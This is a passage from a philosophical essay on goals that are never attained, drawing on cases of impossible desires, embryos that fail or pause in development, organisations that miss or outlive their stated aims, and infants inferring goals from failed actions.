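DiPaolo and Behrends reply that Agatha probably also has a more modest desire, to have fewer of her desires satisfied, and that the pill promotes that desire instead. Likewise, a person who wants to live forever probably also wants to live another thousand years. If Agatha has no such modest desire, it is no longer obvious that she has any reason to take the pill.

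Sharadin (2016), in *Checking the Neighborhood*, replies that we must then explain why Agatha has reason to want the modest thing. The obvious explanation is that she wants the impossible thing. But if all reasons involve promotion, having the modest desire must promote the impossible desire, and the problem returns. Sharadin mentions that one could avoid this by denying that all reasons involve promotion, or by treating the link between the two desires as merely psychological.

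Lin also thinks that neighbouring desires explain most such cases. If Agatha really had none, he says, the pill's being slightly unpleasant would be enough to make refusing it the better choice. Sharadin and Dellsén disagree. They imagine a second pill that frustrates one more desire than the first, and find it bewildering to say that she has no more reason to take the second pill than the first, while Elson finds this entirely natural.

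To get past this stalemate, Elson looks for a goal without obvious neighbours. In his example, he is in Montreal and wants to drive across Canada to watch the sun set over the Pacific, but the world has run out of fuel, and his tank will take him only as far as Saskatchewan. Driving there would bring him much closer to the coast, but it would be pointless. Similarly, if he most wanted to reach another star in his lifetime, he would have no reason to take the lift to the top floor of a tall building, even if that brought him slightly nearer to one.

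These examples are persuasive about goals that people care about achieving only in full. Sharadin and Dellsén could reply that fit needn't depend on distance, since they allow it to vary with what matters to the person. If only the sunset matters to the driver, Saskatchewan has a fit of zero. But then nothing he can do promotes the goal, which is also what a purely probabilistic definition implies. The same is true of the manager who has no use for a rota that only comes close.

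Partial attainment is more useful in the case of the charity that wants to end poverty. A programme that halves poverty brings the world closer to what the founders wanted, even if the remaining poverty never ends. A defender of the probability account can say that the founders also wanted less poverty, which the programme achieved. In practice, it makes little difference which account is right.

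### Removing obstacles

An act might also promote a goal by removing an obstacle. Suppose two fallen trees block the commuter's railway line and she gets a crew to clear the first. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will clear the second in time, she has raised her chance of reaching the office by train from zero to 10 per cent, so her act already counts as promotion under the ordinary definition. If the second tree is certain to stay, her chance is still zero.

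Clearing one obstacle seems worthwhile only if there is some chance of getting past the rest, and in that case clearing it raises the probability of reaching the goal. We could say that she has promoted her goal even without that chance, because she would now get through if the second tree weren't there, and this is a real change on the line. But the driver in Saskatchewan could say something similar, since he would now need only half as much fuel to reach the Pacific, and his drive was still pointless.

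Strictly impossible goals often have no obstacles to remove. Hobbes already had a straightedge, a compass and plenty of time when he tried to square the circle, and only a different goal would have helped the manager.

### Pursuing what one cannot promote

The remaining reply is to accept the zero-probability argument but deny that it bears on whether people can have impossible goals. Hobbes pursued the goal of squaring the circle, though nothing he did promoted it. This is the most plausible of the four replies, at least for goals that don't come in degrees, because it doesn't require changing the definition of promotion and we have independent reasons to think Hobbes had the goal.

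Anyone who thinks that our reasons depend on promotion must say that Hobbes's desire gave him no reason to draw one arc rather than another, though he thought it did. That is acceptable if reasons depend on the facts, as they seem to in the case of the leaky umbrella. But promotion can't explain why drawing arcs was part of his attempt and eating dinner was not, since both left his chance of success at zero. The difference must lie in how he thought the arcs would lead to a square.

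Promotion and pursuit can also occur separately when the goal is attainable. The baker whose early opening makes the street safer promotes a goal by accident, without pursuing it. The parrot's owner pursues a goal without promoting it if she tries to get the bird back by running through the park with a net, calling its name, and frightens it so badly that the chance of its return falls from 2 to 1 per cent.

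Sharadin describes a similar case, in which an activist calls for stricter pollution controls but provokes such hostility that people become less likely to act responsibly. He says she still promotes environmental responsibility, because a world in which more people call for it is more like one in which her cause has succeeded. It seems simpler to say that she is pursuing this goal while making it less likely. Otherwise we would have to say that her campaign promotes the goal even if the goal would have been more likely without it.

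## Embryos that do not complete their development

An embryo has no beliefs about where its development will end, so nobody can identify its goal from its own idea of success. Biologists still describe development as directed at an outcome, mainly because embryos often reach a normal form even after a disturbance to the usual sequence of steps. Braithwaite and Nagel looked for this plasticity and persistence. Embryologists have tested for it by taking embryos apart and by displacing their organs.

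### Separated cells and displaced faces

In the 1880s the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux let a frog's egg divide once, killed one of the two cells with a hot needle and watched the other develop. The surviving cell developed into half an embryo. His rival Hans Driesch, in his Gifford Lectures, compared it to a whole embryo cut in two with a razor. Each cell seemed committed from the start to building its own half of the body.

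Driesch tried something similar with sea urchins in 1891, but he kept all the cells alive. According to Memorial University's *Driesch experiment*, he shook embryos of two or four cells until the cells separated. Each cell, which would normally have formed only a half or a quarter of the animal, grew into a complete but somewhat smaller larva. Roux objected that the shaking had injured the cells and activated a reserve power of healing. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia reports that J. F. McClendon repeated Driesch's result with frogs in 1910, so the difference between frogs and sea urchins did not explain the disagreement. Roux had left the dead cell attached, and it apparently limited the living one's development. Parts of a human embryo can also form whole individuals, as when an early embryo splits and develops into identical twins.

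Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin studied a later stage of development in 2012. In embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, they disabled a protein that pumps hydrogen ions across cell membranes, which gave the tadpoles a wide range of facial defects. They measured the shape and position of the facial parts as the tadpoles grew. Over the first few months, many of the misshapen jaws and gill supports became more normal. The displaced parts also moved differently from the same parts in a healthy tadpole, so they were not just completing their usual movements late.

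Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, tested how general this ability is. They produced facial defects in four ways, stained the cartilage of 15 to 33 tadpoles per group at each stage, and scored it as normal, moderately malformed or severely malformed. After treatment with the drug thioridazine, more than 60 per cent of tadpoles had severe defects at an early stage, but only 13 per cent did a few stages later. With ethanol, the share fell from 24 to 12 per cent. When they blocked a gene needed for making cartilage, the share of visibly malformed tadpoles fell from about 80 to 43 per cent. Staining kills the tadpole, so these figures compare different animals, and the share could have fallen because the worst cases died. But Pinet and colleagues also followed individual tadpoles treated with thioridazine,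 and most of those with misshapen eyes came to match untreated ones.

A fourth treatment, the drug ICI 118,551, left 90 to 98 per cent of tadpoles with severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but can't make a missing piece from nothing. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found that tadpoles treated with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, had narrow jaws that became narrower with age. Their eyes were normal at first but abnormal later. But tadpoles of the same ages treated with thioridazine mostly recovered.

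### How many human embryos are lost

Embryos often fail to complete their development even when no experimenter interferes. Textbooks and reviews commonly say that 70 per cent or more of human embryos die between fertilisation and birth. Jarvis (2017), in *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction*, traces such figures to their sources and argues that the evidence doesn't support them.

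In a short article in *The Lancet* in 1975, Roberts and Lowe estimated that 78 per cent of fertilised eggs are lost before birth. They started with the 2.4 million married women in their twenties in England and Wales in 1971, and guessed how often the women had sex, how often it was unprotected, how many days of each cycle were fertile and how often fertilisation followed. This gave about 2.26 million fertilised eggs, but only 505,000 babies were born. Jarvis shows that the result depends heavily on the guesses. If four of them were a quarter lower and the menstrual cycle a tenth longer, the loss would be 22 per cent, and opposite changes would make it 92 per cent. The lower figure is barely enough to account for the miscarriages that doctors already know about. The higher figure would mean that women had less than a one in ten chance of a successful pregnancy per cycle, when the observed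 rate of conception is 20 to 30 per cent.

Better evidence comes from hCG, a hormone that the embryo produces when it implants, about a week after fertilisation. Studies that tested women's urine for hCG found that about a third of implanted embryos die before birth. Nobody can directly measure losses before implantation. In *Estimating limits for natural human embryo mortality* (2016), Jarvis re-analysed three of these studies to set limits on those earlier losses, and his later article gives a plausible range of 10 to 40 per cent. So of 100 fertilised eggs, between 60 and 90 would implant and roughly 40 to 60 would become babies.

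Other recent estimates are mostly close to this. *The right to science in sexual and reproductive health* says that about 30 per cent of fertilised eggs fail to implant, 30 per cent of the rest stop developing before any clinical sign of pregnancy, and 10 to 15 per cent of recognised pregnancies miscarry. At these rates, 42 to 44 of every 100 fertilised eggs lead to a birth. However, *In Vitro Culture of Mammalian Embryos* still describes the total loss as unknown, and higher estimates of loss have influenced the law. In 2002 an English judge, relying on expert evidence, said that fewer than 15 per cent of fertilised eggs lead to a birth. Jarvis (2020) disputes this figure in *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction*.

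### Why "directed at" cannot mean "usually reaches"

Suppose development were directed at birth only if it usually ended in birth. Human embryos would then be developing towards birth if 40 per cent of them were lost, but not if 60 per cent were. We would need a better estimate of deaths in the first week before we could say what any embryo was developing towards. Jarvis also expects the rate of loss to vary substantially between women, so two embryos that were exactly alike could have different goals because of what happened to their siblings.

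One could reply that the figures include embryos that never had a chance, and that perhaps most of the others are born. *Miscarriage and the Microbiome* reports that about 50 to 70 per cent of early miscarriages involve the wrong number of chromosomes. But this reply doesn't work for plants. Babcock and McShea (2023) point out in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* that the vast majority of acorns end up as squirrel food, and there is nothing wrong with most of them. Nobody would say that an acorn's development is directed at being eaten, even though that is what usually happens. For Babcock and McShea, the possibility of failure is part of what makes a word like "aim" appropriate, because there would be little point in saying that acorns aim at becoming oaks if they all became oaks.

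### A healthy embryo that something kills

*Retrospective Analysis of 1168 Cases of Ovular Decidual Tissue from First-Trimester Abortions* distinguishes pregnancies that fail because the embryo is abnormal from those in which the mother's body fails to maintain a normal embryo or destroys it. For example, fibrin, a clotting protein, may build up around the placenta and cut off the supply to a normal embryo.

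If such an embryo dies at seven weeks, it seems right to say that it was developing into a baby. On Landman's account of the progressive, we set the disease aside, as we set aside the truck that hit Mary, and the embryo then has a good chance of continuing to develop. But it is less obvious which outcome was its goal. The embryo had already completed gastrulation, the stage at which it forms its main layers of tissue, and Okasha notes that biologists treat gastrulation as a goal-directed process in its own right. He thinks that when one result leads to another, picking out "the" goal is probably partly a matter of convention.

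The experiments make it safer to say that the embryo was developing towards a normal human body than towards birth. Driesch's cells and the thioridazine tadpoles compensated for disturbances in a way that restored a normal body shape. The experiments provide no evidence about birth, which sea urchins and frogs don't go through, and which in humans depends heavily on the mother's muscles and hormones.

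### An embryo that pauses

In some mammals, a healthy embryo stops developing for a time and then starts again. Biologists call this pause diapause. Roe deer mate in July and August, but the embryo spends the autumn as a small hollow ball of cells that floats in the womb and hardly grows. It starts growing quickly again around the turn of the year, and the fawn is born in May or June. In the tammar wallaby, an Australian marsupial, a mother who is suckling a joey can also carry an embryo of about a hundred cells that doesn't grow at all. If a researcher takes the joey away during the first half of the year, the embryo starts developing again, and the mother gives birth about four weeks later.

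The paused wallaby embryo differs from a failed one in that the right signal would restart its development. An observer who looked only at its growth might mistake it for a failed embryo. If a fox killed the mother during the pause, the embryo would never resume developing, but it would have had the capacity to do so throughout the pause.

The wallaby embryo hardly seems to be pursuing anything during the pause, because pursuit is a kind of behaviour and the embryo is barely doing anything. In Tugby's terms, its goal-directedness is latent rather than active, like that of a missile before launch, which has the means to correct its course but is not yet on one. Waiting could still be part of a pursuit, as a commuter standing on a platform is on her way to work, and it does have a use, since fawns born in spring have more to eat. But the mother's hormones largely control when the embryo waits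 and when it resumes, so it is more natural to say that the timing serves a goal of hers than that the embryo is pursuing one.

### An embryo that could never have developed fully

A triploid embryo has three complete sets of chromosomes instead of two. *Maternal age and genome-wide failure of meiotic recombination* reports on cells taken from 96,660 human embryos created by fertility treatment. About 1.1 per cent of the embryos had extra or missing sets. Such embryos are not viable, and they account for about a tenth of all pregnancy losses. But the ones in this study had all lived for several days and formed a hollow ball of cells, as healthy embryos do.

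On day four, a triploid embryo may be doing much the same as a healthy one. If the healthy embryo is already developing towards a human body, one might ask what the triploid embryo lacks, other than the ability to complete its development. A man who has had three piano lessons can't play a Chopin study, yet playing it may still be his goal. But he has an idea of what he is trying to play. Unless the embryo has something similar, we might say only that it belongs to a kind whose members normally develop into human beings. On Landman's account, it would then be false that this embryo was developing into a baby, because the obstacle is internal to it.

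Theories that appeal to selected functions avoid this conclusion. The triploid embryo's mechanisms exist because they helped earlier embryos become adults, so its development has the same goal as a healthy embryo's. But by this reasoning, an individual's development would have that goal however badly the individual was damaged. The ivermectin tadpoles would also have the goal of a normal face, although their faces were becoming less normal.

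We can ask instead which outcomes the individual embryo would still reach after a disturbance. An experiment by the biologist Theodor Boveri helps answer this. Sea-urchin eggs fertilised by two sperm often divide directly into four cells, which receive uneven shares of the chromosomes. When Boveri separated these cells, hardly any became larvae, although separated cells from normal embryos did. But many still completed gastrulation, so they could make up for the loss of their neighbours up to that point.

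Boveri's damaged embryos seem to have shared the goals of healthy ones for the stages they could still reach by an unusual route. Triploid embryos may be similar, but the fertility treatment study did not test how they respond to disturbance. For later stages, which these embryos do not reach, we cannot observe them compensating, so the claim that they have the same goals must rest on their ancestry or on something inside them that specifies the outcome.

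### Whether embryos literally have goals

Ernst Mayr held that an evolved program inside the embryo specifies the outcome. As Okasha explains, Mayr mainly meant instructions in the DNA, though he allowed for "open" programs that experience can modify. The program exists before development begins, so the outcome doesn't have to cause anything from the future, or even occur. The healthy embryo and the paused one therefore both have goals on Mayr's view.

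His view is less clear about defective embryos. A triploid embryo has three copies of each chromosome, so it still contains all the instructions even if it cannot complete its development. Some of Boveri's cells were missing chromosomes, and it is doubtful whether they still contained instructions for a complete larva.

Okasha thinks the idea of a program is at best a metaphor. Genes respond to conditions around them, and outside triggers often determine which ones are active, so it is misleading to describe them as a fixed set of instructions that controls the process. Steinberg (1998) notes in *Goal-directedness in embryonic development* that when experimenters disarrange the parts of an embryo, the parts often reassemble into roughly the right structure by abnormal routes, which he calls goal-directed. But tissues that never meet in nature also arrange themselves into orderly layers, the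 same way each time. Natural selection can't have produced instructions for a structure that had never existed. Steinberg explains the layers by a simple local behaviour that the cells repeat throughout the tissue. If that behaviour can produce an orderly result that nobody would call a goal, then an orderly result is not enough to show that an embryo has a goal.

Okasha considers whether talk of goals in biology states an objective fact, reflects a human bias, or is a useful way of thinking that isn't literally true. He thinks the case for objective fact depends on finding an internal mechanism that goal-directed processes share. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the outcome and helps to produce it. For embryos, the genes would presumably have to represent the adult body. Some philosophers defend this, but it is more controversial than the claim that brains represent things.

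The case for bias starts with how varied the examples are. A tadpole turns into a frog, a body keeps its temperature steady and a person writes an article, and explaining one of these does little to explain the others. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps all these processes merely remind us of someone trying to do something.

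The tadpole experiments partly answer this, because the jaws measurably moved towards their normal positions by unusual routes. A sceptic can accept the measurements and still deny that the jaw has anything important in common with a commuter on her way to work. But if compensation is the objective part of the claim, it supports attributing goals only to embryos that compensate. It doesn't support saying that an ivermectin-treated tadpole was developing towards a normal face.

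Okasha mainly defends the third option, a useful way of thinking, for a different purpose. Biologists who want to explain why a behaviour evolved often treat the animal as an agent whose goal is to reproduce. He argues that this helps as long as the animal's traits all serve that one purpose, which they usually do, but misleads when genes within one body have conflicting interests. In one species of fruit fly, for example, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that prevents them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome, which benefits the X chromosome and not the fly. Embryos may be another difficult case. As Okasha notes in discussing the biologist Robert Trivers, a gene inherited from the father may have no genetic interest in the mother's later offspring, while other genes in the same body do. Selection might therefore favour taking different amounts from the mother for different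 genes in the embryo, and the question of what the embryo is trying to get would have no single answer.

Babcock and McShea think that goals are real but that Mayr was wrong about where to find them. In their theory, a larger physical structure, which they call a field, guides a goal-directed thing from outside. A bacterium swims towards food because the food spreads through the water and is more concentrated in one direction. The bacterium needs machinery to detect the difference, but nothing inside it indicates where the food is. A field only has to be outside the thing it guides, so a field within an embryo can guide the embryo's smaller parts. Babcock and McShea argue that an embryo's development is regulated by patterns of chemical signals and gene activity spread across it, rather than by individual genes.

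A field can be present even if nothing reaches the place it leads to, so the theory can count a healthy embryo that dies as having been directed toward completing its development. Whether a triploid embryo is also directed toward that goal would depend on whether the fields that guide later development ever form. The theory's standard for goal-directedness is low, since even a ball rolling down a funnel meets it to a small degree.

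Driesch's experiment is harder for Babcock and McShea's account to explain. When he shook the cells of an embryo apart, he also broke up any field that extended across them, yet each cell grew into a whole larva. The field must have formed again at a smaller size, and the account must explain why it took the right shape. If another field guided it, the same question arises about that field. If the chemistry inside the single cell was enough, the cell's own machinery did much of the guiding that Babcock and McShea attribute to fields.

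## Organisations whose aims are never reached

*Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* reports that the sociologist Talcott Parsons thought an organisation is defined by being directed at a specific goal. A charity's goal may seem easier to identify than an embryo's, because the founders usually write it down. But the founders may be long dead, and the people who now run the charity may want different things from it. If the charity never attains its written goal, one may doubt whether the charity itself ever had that goal, or only some of the people in it.

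### Whether a group can have goals of its own

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for being an agent, building on a 2011 book he wrote with Philip Pettit. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It must also be able to act in pursuit of those goals in the light of those beliefs. An army can meet all three conditions. Its maps and scouts' reports represent where the enemy is, its war plan represents what it is to capture, and its officers use both to direct the troops. It can meet these conditions without winning, so an army that loses every battle may still have had the goal of victory. A crowd of pedestrians doesn't meet the conditions. List thinks a group of villagers who cooperate on some public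 good doesn't either, because only the individual villagers are agents.

Others think that only the members of an organisation have goals. Richard Cyert and James March took this view in 1963. Ephraim Yuchtman and Stanley Seashore took a similar view in 1967, and proposed judging an organisation by how well it competes for resources. On this view, "the charity wants to end poverty" is shorthand for what its trustees, staff or donors want. List replies that social scientists can't make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to believe that they are agents. He adds that a group can be an agent even when its members disagree about its objectives.

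A group's view can also differ from the views of most of its members. Suppose the three trustees of a medical charity have agreed to open a clinic if the town needs one and the charity can afford it.

| Trustee | Does the town need a clinic? | Can the charity afford one? | Should it open one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

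The majority's views are inconsistent even though each trustee's are consistent. If the trustees vote only on the first two questions and accept whatever follows, the charity will open a clinic that two of the three oppose. List and Pettit think we have to treat the charity as an agent with its own views to understand such a decision.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen objects that members can exploit a rule like this. If Ben cares most about stopping the clinic, he can vote insincerely that the town doesn't need one. The vote on need is then two to one against, and the plan fails. The charity now officially holds that the town needs no clinic, though two of its trustees believe it does. Knowing what Ben wants would help someone predict this, but treating the charity as a rational agent that responds to evidence would not.

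Moen's argument weakens claims about what the charity believes more than claims about its goal. Even while Ben is voting tactically, the trustees are discussing clinics rather than racehorses, as an observer who took the charity's goal to be treating the sick could have predicted. People who think only individuals have goals can also make sense of the losing army, since its commanders planned for victory and gave orders accordingly.

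### Ideals and operative goals

In 1960 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni criticised the usual method of measuring an organisation's effectiveness, which was to compare its results with its goals. Goals are ideals, he argued, while an organisation is a real system of people with limited time and money, so we can know without studying any organisations that nearly all of them will fail by this measure. In a 1964 book he compared the method to an engineer calling all light bulbs ineffective because they turn only about 5 per cent of their electricity into light, when it is more useful to compare bulbs with one another.

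Etzioni preferred to ask how an organisation should divide its resources to serve its goal well. A charity that spent all its income on food for the poor and none on raising money or training staff would have nothing to spend the next year. Pursuing a goal therefore includes some spending that doesn't directly serve it. His criticism is about how to judge organisations, and doesn't show that they lack the goals they fail to reach. If he is right, organisations fall short so often that doing so is little reason to doubt that they have their stated goals.

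It can be hard to find out how far an organisation has fallen short of its goals. In *An Ineffective Effectiveness Study and Some Suggestions for Future Research*, Hall and Clark asked members of 73 human service organisations how effective their organisations were. The answers did not match other indicators for the same goals. Hall and Clark concluded that looking for a single measure of effectiveness was fruitless, partly because an organisation's goals contradict one another.

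Charles Perrow, another sociologist, distinguished in 1961 between official and operative goals. Official goals are the general purposes stated in an organisation's charter, annual reports and public statements. Operative goals are the ends it seeks through its actual policies, whatever the charter says. Kerr (1975), in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, quotes Perrow's remark that official goals are "purposely vague and general". Kerr's example of an official goal, that all Americans are entitled to health care, offends nobody. More people object to operative goals because these have to specify where the money will come from and what will have to wait.

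An organisation's behaviour can drift away from its official goal without anyone lying about that goal. Kerr compares American soldiers in two wars, assuming that most of them wanted above all to get home alive. In the Second World War they would go home when their side won, so they had a personal reason to help win. In Vietnam a soldier went home when his tour of duty ended, whatever the state of the war, so the same wish gave him a reason to avoid danger until then. The soldiers' reasons differed in this way even though the generals may have been equally keen to win both wars.

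An organisation's operative goal can differ from what it achieves. A hospital may hire surgeons, buy scanners and arrange its wards in order to cure a certain cancer, and still rarely cure it.

Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, is more sceptical about goals of either kind. He argues that organisations mostly act without reflection, then create problems, threats and successes to justify their actions. A goal that managers think of only after acting cannot explain the action. Dated plans and minutes sometimes show which came first.

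### Outliving failure and success

Meyer and Zucker, in *Permanently Failing Organizations*, point to many organisations that perform badly for years and survive, although economists have long held that efficient organisations replace inefficient ones. They ask separately how well an organisation performs and why it persists. Part of their explanation is that many people depend on an organisation's existence more than on its performance. Suppose a mill loses money every year. Its owners would like to close it, but its workers need their wages, its suppliers need the orders and the town needs both. If these people are powerful enough to keep the mill open but can't make it profitable, it will go on losing money.

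The mill could stay open even if survival isn't its real goal. Each of these people may want only wages or orders, and the mill may stay open as a result without anyone aiming to keep it open. Its managers may have been trying to make a profit all along. We would have better evidence that survival was the goal if the managers gave up something else for it, as when a charity's managers drop work they think valuable because donors dislike it.

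Organisations can also continue after achieving their aims. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. David Sills's *The Volunteers* (1957) describes its volunteers and its history up to that time. The foundation paid for patients' care, funded Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and sponsored a 1954 trial of about 1.8 million children. The vaccine worked, and American cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957. In 1958 the foundation, now called the March of Dimes, took up birth defects and arthritis.

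The foundation probably had a goal, largely attained it and then adopted another because it had thousands of volunteers who were good at raising money. If it had only ever been trying to keep itself going, it would have had little reason to pay for a vaccine, since a successful one would end the disease that people were giving money to fight. The mill and the foundation both survived, so survival alone is weak evidence about what either was pursuing.

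### The purpose of a system is what it does

Stafford Beer, a management consultant who applied cybernetics to business, had a maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by train, because he lived forty miles from a mainline station. He accepted that such conclusions may be absurd, but thought they supported his view that it is observers who attribute purposes to systems.

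The maxim is most useful when a professed goal is a cover. The directors of a company may say in every speech that safety comes first while its accident rate stays among the worst in the industry. If they know the rate and could afford to reduce it, but don't, their speeches are poor evidence of what they are pursuing. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are precisely what its designers intended. Starting there may stop an investigator from taking a mission statement on trust.

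Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a cancer hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can, but cures only two-thirds because cancer is hard to cure. The Ukrainian army is trying to win, but it is in a long stalemate because Russia is trying to win too. The maxim would make these results the purposes of the hospital and the army. It also turns side effects into purposes. New York's buses emit a great deal of carbon dioxide, but the city runs them to carry passengers. Since the buses do both, the maxim still faces the difficulty of multiple goals.

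Alexander's readers defended the maxim in about half a dozen incompatible ways, and he replied in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the maxim's initials). The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees that we should consider this, but says the maxim wrongly rules out other explanations.

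Charles Lehman defended Beer's claim that there is no point in attributing to a system a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. Alexander replied with the example of Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. If we assume the service is trying to stop this infiltration, we can predict that it will question security staff and try to intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, its next actions are hard to predict.

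Another reader insisted that a hospital is designed to cure 66 per cent of its patients, given its money, doctors and drugs. Alexander replied that if the rate were about to rise to 70 per cent, the hospital's managers would be pleased and would dismiss anyone who proposed bringing it back down. In Nagel's terms, the hospital compensates for changes that would lower the rate but not for changes that would raise it, so 66 per cent is not the state it is directed at.

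Several readers said that Beer was treating a system as a black box and looking only at what came out of it, so the maxim was never about intentions. Alexander accepts this as a method for specialists, but points out that in ordinary life we have other evidence, such as what officials say and who lobbied them, and sees no reason to ignore it.

The maxim can also mislead us about what counts as one system. A reader suspected that San Francisco's homelessness charities existed to collect money, having heard that they had received billions to solve the problem and that it then got worse. Alexander replied that some of these groups build shelters, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Both kinds of group may be doing what they claim and cancelling out each other's work. By List's conditions, they are probably not a single agent, so they have no shared goal to hide.

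### Telling a sincere goal from a false one

Beer's defenders are right that failure can be evidence against a stated goal, at least when the people in charge know about the failure and could avoid it. To find out whether they are pursuing the goal despite the failure, we have to look at what they do with the means they have.

Budgets are usually the easiest evidence to get. If a charity's trustees spend most of its income on their own offices, and build bigger ones whenever donations rise, they are probably not trying very hard to end poverty. But Etzioni's point about maintenance applies here, and a charity that gives legal advice will spend most of its money on salaries. Changes can be more informative than totals, because when income falls by a third, the trustees have to choose what to protect.

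Responses to setbacks are harder to fake. In 2019 the charity Evidence Action ended a programme that helped poor people in rural Bangladesh travel for seasonal work, partly because a large trial had found that it wasn't working at scale. Managers who only wanted to be seen running the programme would have had good reason to play down the trial. The lifeguard who adjusts his compressions to the swimmer's state gives similar evidence, and we don't need to see a success in either case. A failure to adapt is less conclusive because, according to Starbuck, organisations generally change too little, whatever they are trying to do.

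Leah Libresco Sargeant, another of Alexander's readers, suggested a test based on the Catholic principle of double effect, which distinguishes the effects a person intends from those they merely foresee. Her test is whether a system would switch if it could produce the good effect without the bad one. A bus company would presumably accept clean buses that cost no more to run, so emitting carbon dioxide is not its goal. Alexander thought the test was interesting but worried about charities with divided leadership. If a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, and everyone except the chief executive supported the change, it is unclear what "the charity" would choose. One could ask who has the power to decide. If the chief executive controls the board, high pay is among the charity's operative goals, whatever its donors think.

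Real organisations seldom face such a clear choice, but their stated goals often conflict with their other interests. The polio foundation paid for research that threatened its appeal to donors. Kerr describes orphanages that officially existed to place children in good homes, but whose directors gained larger budgets and more prestige by keeping more children. If a director turns away suitable parents for trivial reasons, we should doubt that finding homes is the operative goal, even if the director sincerely believes in high standards.

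Even if a charity that fights poverty passed all these tests, we might not be able to tell whether its founders defined poverty by a fixed income or as belonging to the poorest tenth, and so whether its goal is attainable. If everyone rose above the fixed income, a charity that used the first definition would have to close or find a new cause, as the polio foundation did, while one that used the second would still have people to help.

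## Inferring a goal from failed or unfinished behaviour

An investigator who doubts a charity's stated goal can read its minutes and follow its budget for years, but we usually infer goals from much less evidence. If a stranger at a bus stop pats one pocket after another, we assume within seconds that she is looking for something, probably her ticket, whether or not she finds it. Psychologists have studied how early in life people can make such inferences and whether other animals can make them too. Computer scientists have tried to express the reasoning as a calculation.

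### Children who finish what an adult could not

Toddlers can't easily tell a researcher what they think someone is trying to do, so Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, relied on their habit of copying adults. An adult sat across the table from an 18-month-old and held a small dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard enough. The adult gripped both ends and pulled three times, but each time one hand slipped off and the dumbbell stayed in one piece. The adult did not look disappointed or mention the task. The child then had 20 seconds to play with the dumbbell.

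With one of the four other toys, the adult aimed a stick at a button and missed. With another, the adult dropped a loop beside the prong it was meant to hang on. The misses went in different directions, so they did not lead step by step to success.

Ten children who saw these failures performed the intended action in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent for another ten who saw the adult succeed. The rate was 24 per cent among children who saw no demonstration and 20 per cent among those who watched the adult handle the toys in other ways. Nine of the ten children in the last group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Children of this age therefore do copy pointless movements, but those who saw the failures generally pulled the dumbbell apart instead of letting a hand slip off it.

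In a second experiment with 60 children, half saw a person try and fail to pull the dumbbell apart. The other half saw a machine with two mechanical arms make the same movements, its pincers slipping off the ends. Both groups watched closely, but 60 per cent of the children who had seen the person then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who had seen the machine.

Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not things, in terms of goals. But the machine in his study was a box with arms, and children may be more willing to attribute goals to machines that look human. According to the review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*, infants as young as six and a half months could identify the goals of a humanoid robot.

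Meltzoff was more cautious about what the children thought was in the adult's mind. They may have seen the pulling as directed at separating the dumbbell without supposing that the adult intended to separate it. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* describes a related dispute over whether the task tests children's understanding of intentions or only of desires. In that study, children with and without autism were equally good at finishing the experimenter's failed actions.

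### Whether the toys gave the answer away

Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello repeated the experiment in 1999. After seeing failed attempts, the 18-month-olds performed the intended action in 72 per cent of trials, but the 12-month-olds seldom did.

A more serious doubt is that the children may have learnt what the toys could do rather than what the adult was trying to do. A child who sees a loop repeatedly land beside a prong can think of hanging it there without considering what the adult wants. To test this, Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (2002), used a screen to hide the adult's actions from one group of 19-month-olds, who saw each toy only before and after the action. The table compares the paper's first experiment with Meltzoff's.

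| What the children saw | Intended action within 20 seconds, Meltzoff | Intended action within 20 seconds, Huang and colleagues | Intended action as the child's first action, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| The adult failing | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| Only the toy before and after | Not tested | 48% | 26% |
| The adult handling the toy in other ways | 20% | 25% | 12% |
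| No demonstration | 24% | Not tested | Not tested |

The children who saw the failures did not do significantly better than those who saw only the toy before and after. They were also much less likely than children who had seen a success to perform the intended action first, which suggests that some discovered the action while playing. In a second experiment, the adult only held the parts of most toys close together for ten seconds (for example, with the loop about a centimetre in front of the prong). Children who saw this performed the intended action in 48 per cent of trials, compared with 44 per cent for those who saw failures.

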